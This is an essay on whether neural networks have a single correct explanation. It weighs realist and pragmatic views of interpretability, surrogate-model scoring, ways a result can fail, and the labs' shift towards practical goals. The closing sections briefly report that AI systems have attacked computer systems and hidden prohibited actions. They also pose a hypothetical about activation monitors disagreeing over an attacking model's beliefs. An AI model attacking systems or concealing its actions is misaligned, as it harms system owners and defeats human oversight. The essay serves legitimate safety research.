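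Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede much of this. They write that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's starting concepts and goals, since guaranteeing safety requires more precision than making a crude adjustment. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one also needs a way to measure precision. They also point out that even methods that seem free of theory have some built in. A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into a long list of features, relies on the assumption that few features are active at once and that each has its own direction. Their realism is therefore about what is being explained. Interests affect which explanation is best for us, but all of the explanations are supposed to be about the same ur-explanation.

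### Whether success would be a miracle

Their argument that there is such a target, and that researchers can hit it, adapts an argument for realism about science. Hilary Putnam, who also made the argument about the rock, wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Scientific theories correctly predict things that nobody had observed when the theories were written. This would be an astonishing coincidence if the theories were nowhere near the truth. They are therefore probably close to the truth, and the unseen things they mention, such as electrons, probably exist.

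Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the argument twice. They first apply it to the network, which they treat as a theory because it accurately predicts unseen data. They argue that it would be a miracle if the network's internal states didn't correspond at least roughly to things in the world. They then apply it to the researcher's explanation. If the explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions show that those activations count as representations, they argue that it would be a miracle if the explanation didn't roughly match the ur-explanation.

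The argument about the network supports some correspondence with the world, but not a single correct one. Different networks, and even networks and brains, often develop similar representations. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues that similar constraints, such as similar data, senses and goals, are a more likely explanation than convergence on the best description of reality. Bees see ultraviolet but not red, which suits an animal that has to find flowers. Image networks trained in the usual way rely heavily on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on shape. A network that recognises dog breeds detects different features from one that recognises tumours, and neither is the better model of the world.

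Success depends on real features of the world. A bee, for example, finds flowers because they have ultraviolet patterns. But several different representations can each be good enough to succeed, so we can't tell from success alone which one a system has.

How strongly a passed test supports a researcher's explanation depends on how likely the explanation would be to pass if it were wrong. Suppose we initially give an explanation a 20 per cent chance of being faithful, and a faithful one would pass our test 95 per cent of the time. A pass raises our confidence to about 83 per cent if an unfaithful explanation would pass only 5 per cent of the time, but to only 21 per cent if an unfaithful one would pass 90 per cent of the time. Rotations that fail on small untrained networks are close to the first case. The large non-linear maps that scored almost perfectly on random language models are close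 to the second, where a failure would be more surprising than a pass.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the statistical tests researchers run in practice may fall well short of what the argument needs. They still conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which doesn't follow. If two rival explanations both pass a demanding test, the argument supports them equally. Either the ur-explanation somehow includes both, or one of them passed without being faithful, which should be unlikely if the argument is right. The exhaustive searches of small networks suggest that rival explanations often pass the same test.

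### Explanations as surrogates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* starts from the opposite end. It treats an explanation as a *surrogate*, a simpler model that answers questions about the network on the network's behalf. To judge a surrogate, a researcher has to specify three things:

- the queries it should answer and how often each comes up, written μ
- the class of explanations allowed, written 𝓔
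- a measure of error, D, which compares the surrogate's answer with the network's

The score of an explanation e is its average error over the queries:

L(e) = average over q drawn from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The best explanation is the member of 𝓔 with the lowest L. If the queries are interchange interventions drawn uniformly, and D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L is 1 minus the IIA. The table applies this to the network that confuses smiles with smirks.

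| Queries | Explanations allowed | L for M | L for N | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All swaps | any circuit | 0.02 | 0 | N |
| Swaps between inputs without smirks | any circuit | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Swaps whose source has a smile and a smirk | any circuit | 1 | 0 | N |
| All swaps | circuits made only of equality tests | 0.02 | not allowed | M |

The network is the same in every row. *Dead Salmons* accepts that there is "no single 'correct' explanation of a neural network" and that researchers can choose a task on which their favourite explanation wins. It asks only that they report the choice, so that readers of the last row can see that M won because N was excluded. Once the three choices are fixed, however, finding the best explanation becomes what the paper calls an "objective inference problem", and the 0.02 doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

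The framework also distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample or the settings | A researcher tests M on 50 random swaps. There is a 36 per cent chance that none of them reveals a mistake |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation allowed fits poorly | A researcher allows only circuits that ignore the faces. The best one still gets 12 per cent of the network's answers wrong |
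| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | N and the circuit that compares mouths agree on all ten expressions |
| Mismatch | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | A probe can read off whether the expressions match, and the researcher reports that the network compares them |

Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and comparisons with random networks catch many mismatches. *Dead Salmons* treats non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems. Asking fewer questions doesn't help, and it created a tie in the second row of the earlier table. When explanations tie, an honest report includes all of them, not just the one the search found.

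The paper replies that realists need identifiability as much as anyone, because someone who believes that the network has one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out. This is right, but it is a point about evidence. A realist can answer that there are plenty of facts nobody will ever have evidence for, such as the exact number of dinosaurs alive at noon on some day 100 million years ago.

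That answer works less well for neural networks. Nobody can count the dinosaurs now because they are gone, but a researcher can read every activation in a network and try any intervention on it. If two explanations agree on all of those results, it is hard to see what else inside the network could make only one of them true. The realist would have to look outside the activations, perhaps to the training history, or find a reason to rule out the mapping that one of the explanations depends on.

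### Relative truth and mere usefulness

Both camps now agree that an explanation depends on choices, but there are two quite different ways in which it might.

If a passenger walks towards the back of a train at 5 kilometres an hour while the train moves forward at 100, she is moving backwards at 5 relative to the train and forwards at 95 relative to the ground. Both speeds are equally correct, and her speed is undefined until someone picks a frame of reference. But it is still wrong to say she is moving at 90 relative to the ground, whatever the reason for asking.

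A developer might find that adding a certain vector to a model's activations makes its answers more truthful, and call it "the honesty direction". Suppose he means only that this is a useful way to think of the vector. If the vector later stops helping, he will drop the name, but he won't have discovered that it was false. A colleague who never found the name useful wasn't mistaken either.

We can tell the two cases apart by asking whether people with different aims have to agree once someone has stated all the choices. They have to agree that M gets 2 per cent of evenly drawn swaps wrong, but they can disagree about whether M is the better explanation, unless "better" is short for a stated standard, such as the fewest gates with an IIA above 95 per cent. The claim "the network misrepresents the smirk" can belong to either case. It is true if the standard is the task the network was trained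 on, but if the speaker has no standard in mind and just finds it a natural way to talk, a critic has nothing to check.

*Dead Salmons* describes its view as pragmatic, but by this test most of its recommendations concern relative truth. A researcher's purpose guides her choice of task, but after that the answer can surprise her. Joshi and colleagues show in more detail how a purpose can determine how precise an explanation must be. For a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, any invertible linear recoding of the activations is as good as any other. Steering may only require finding the right block of coordinates, while editing individual pieces of knowledge requires finding each coordinate separately. People with these different aims can therefore disagree about whether an explanation is precise enough without disagreeing about the network.

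The comparison with motion makes scores seem easier to convert than they are. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert a speed in one frame into a speed in the other, but no formula converts a score under rotations into a score under a larger class of mappings. Allowing more mappings can never lower the best possible score, but researchers have to run the search again to find the new score.

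Whether an interpretability claim is useful also depends on facts. The developer's vector presumably raised the share of truthful answers on some set of questions, which is a matter of fact. If he wants to rely on the vector elsewhere, he needs a reason to expect the same effect there. Joshi and colleagues make this objection to the view that interpretability can be wholly pragmatic. They argue that success on a test task is evidence about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. A pragmatist could respond by testing on many more tasks and not worrying about explanations, which is reasonable as long as the tests resemble the cases that matter. Joshi and colleagues warn that "pragmatism without discipline can become an excuse for vagueness", and they worry that people will pick easy tests.

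### A claim with its choices stated

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half were vague enough to be read as stronger than their evidence. They compared each claim's wording with its evidence using the three levels of what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the causal ladder: correlations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Researchers who had only found a correlation might write that a layer "encodes" something, for example, and researchers who had changed one set of components might write about "the" circuit. The count depends on how one reads such wording, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some of it is just the custom of the field.

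They think claims on the top level are especially hard to support, because someone has to specify what stays fixed in the imagined case. This is easier for a single activation, because researchers can rerun a network without randomness on the same prompt and change only that activation, which isn't possible with a patient who has already taken a drug. It is harder for a high-level variable such as "the model's intention to refuse", because researchers need a mapping to know which activations to change.

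A typical claim comes from Geiger and colleagues, who write that the circuit M is a causal abstraction of the network they trained on hierarchical equality. With the choices from the original experiment filled in, it might read:

> The first of this network's three hidden layers has a rotation under which two sets of coordinates act like B1 and B2. When we copied one or both sets from one input to another, the network's final answer agreed with M on almost every trial. This is the best result of three searches, and we scored it on the same examples we used to find the rotation. We drew the inputs from our own task and tested two other high-level models. The best score was 0.60 when we used whole units instead of rotated coordinates.

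The longer version of the claim is clumsier, but it is clearer how to challenge it. A critic could test the same rotation on new examples, or look for a different algorithm that does equally well under rotations. Finding that a non-linear map also fits a rival algorithm would count against the claim that M is *the* algorithm the network uses, but it would not refute the longer version, which doesn't make that claim.

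Stating the choices doesn't justify them, but it lets readers and the researchers agree on the result even if they disagree about whether rotations are the right recodings to allow.

### The laboratories' change of aims

While philosophers and theorists argued about these questions, two of the largest interpretability teams changed their goals. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the past year. The team now works on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well and that suit its members' skills, and it judges progress by measured results. According to Joshi and colleagues, the team picks test tasks on which success would be a step towards some larger goal, and cares more about performance on those tasks than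 about how neat an explanation looks.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Its long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies what he calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction, which suggests that it no longer treats one level of description as the goal.

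Lindsey gives mostly practical reasons. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems, and tools that inspect activations become more important. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide prohibited actions, and people need to find out why.

These are good reasons to change priorities, but they have little bearing on whether networks contain a uniquely correct explanation. At most, the change is weak evidence against the optimistic form of realism. If networks held compact explanations that were easy to extract, teams with full access to the activations might have extracted more of them by now. But a realist can blame the tools or the size of the models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow that a network may rely on "alien concepts", which people could never understand. The ur-explanation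 would then exist, but attempts to extract it would still fail.

Practical work also needs true claims. Lindsey writes that investigations of bad behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Suppose a model has attacked a computer system, and investigators want to know whether it believed the system was a simulation. They have two monitors that read this belief from the model's activations. Each was right in 95 of 100 earlier test cases, but they disagree about this one.

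Both monitors have been equally useful in the past, so their past usefulness can't settle the matter. The investigators could replay the episode, change the state that each monitor reads, and see whether the model still attacks. If only one of the two states makes a difference, they have a reason to trust that monitor about this attack. They would still have to say which change counted as removing the belief, and someone using a different mapping might have changed something else.
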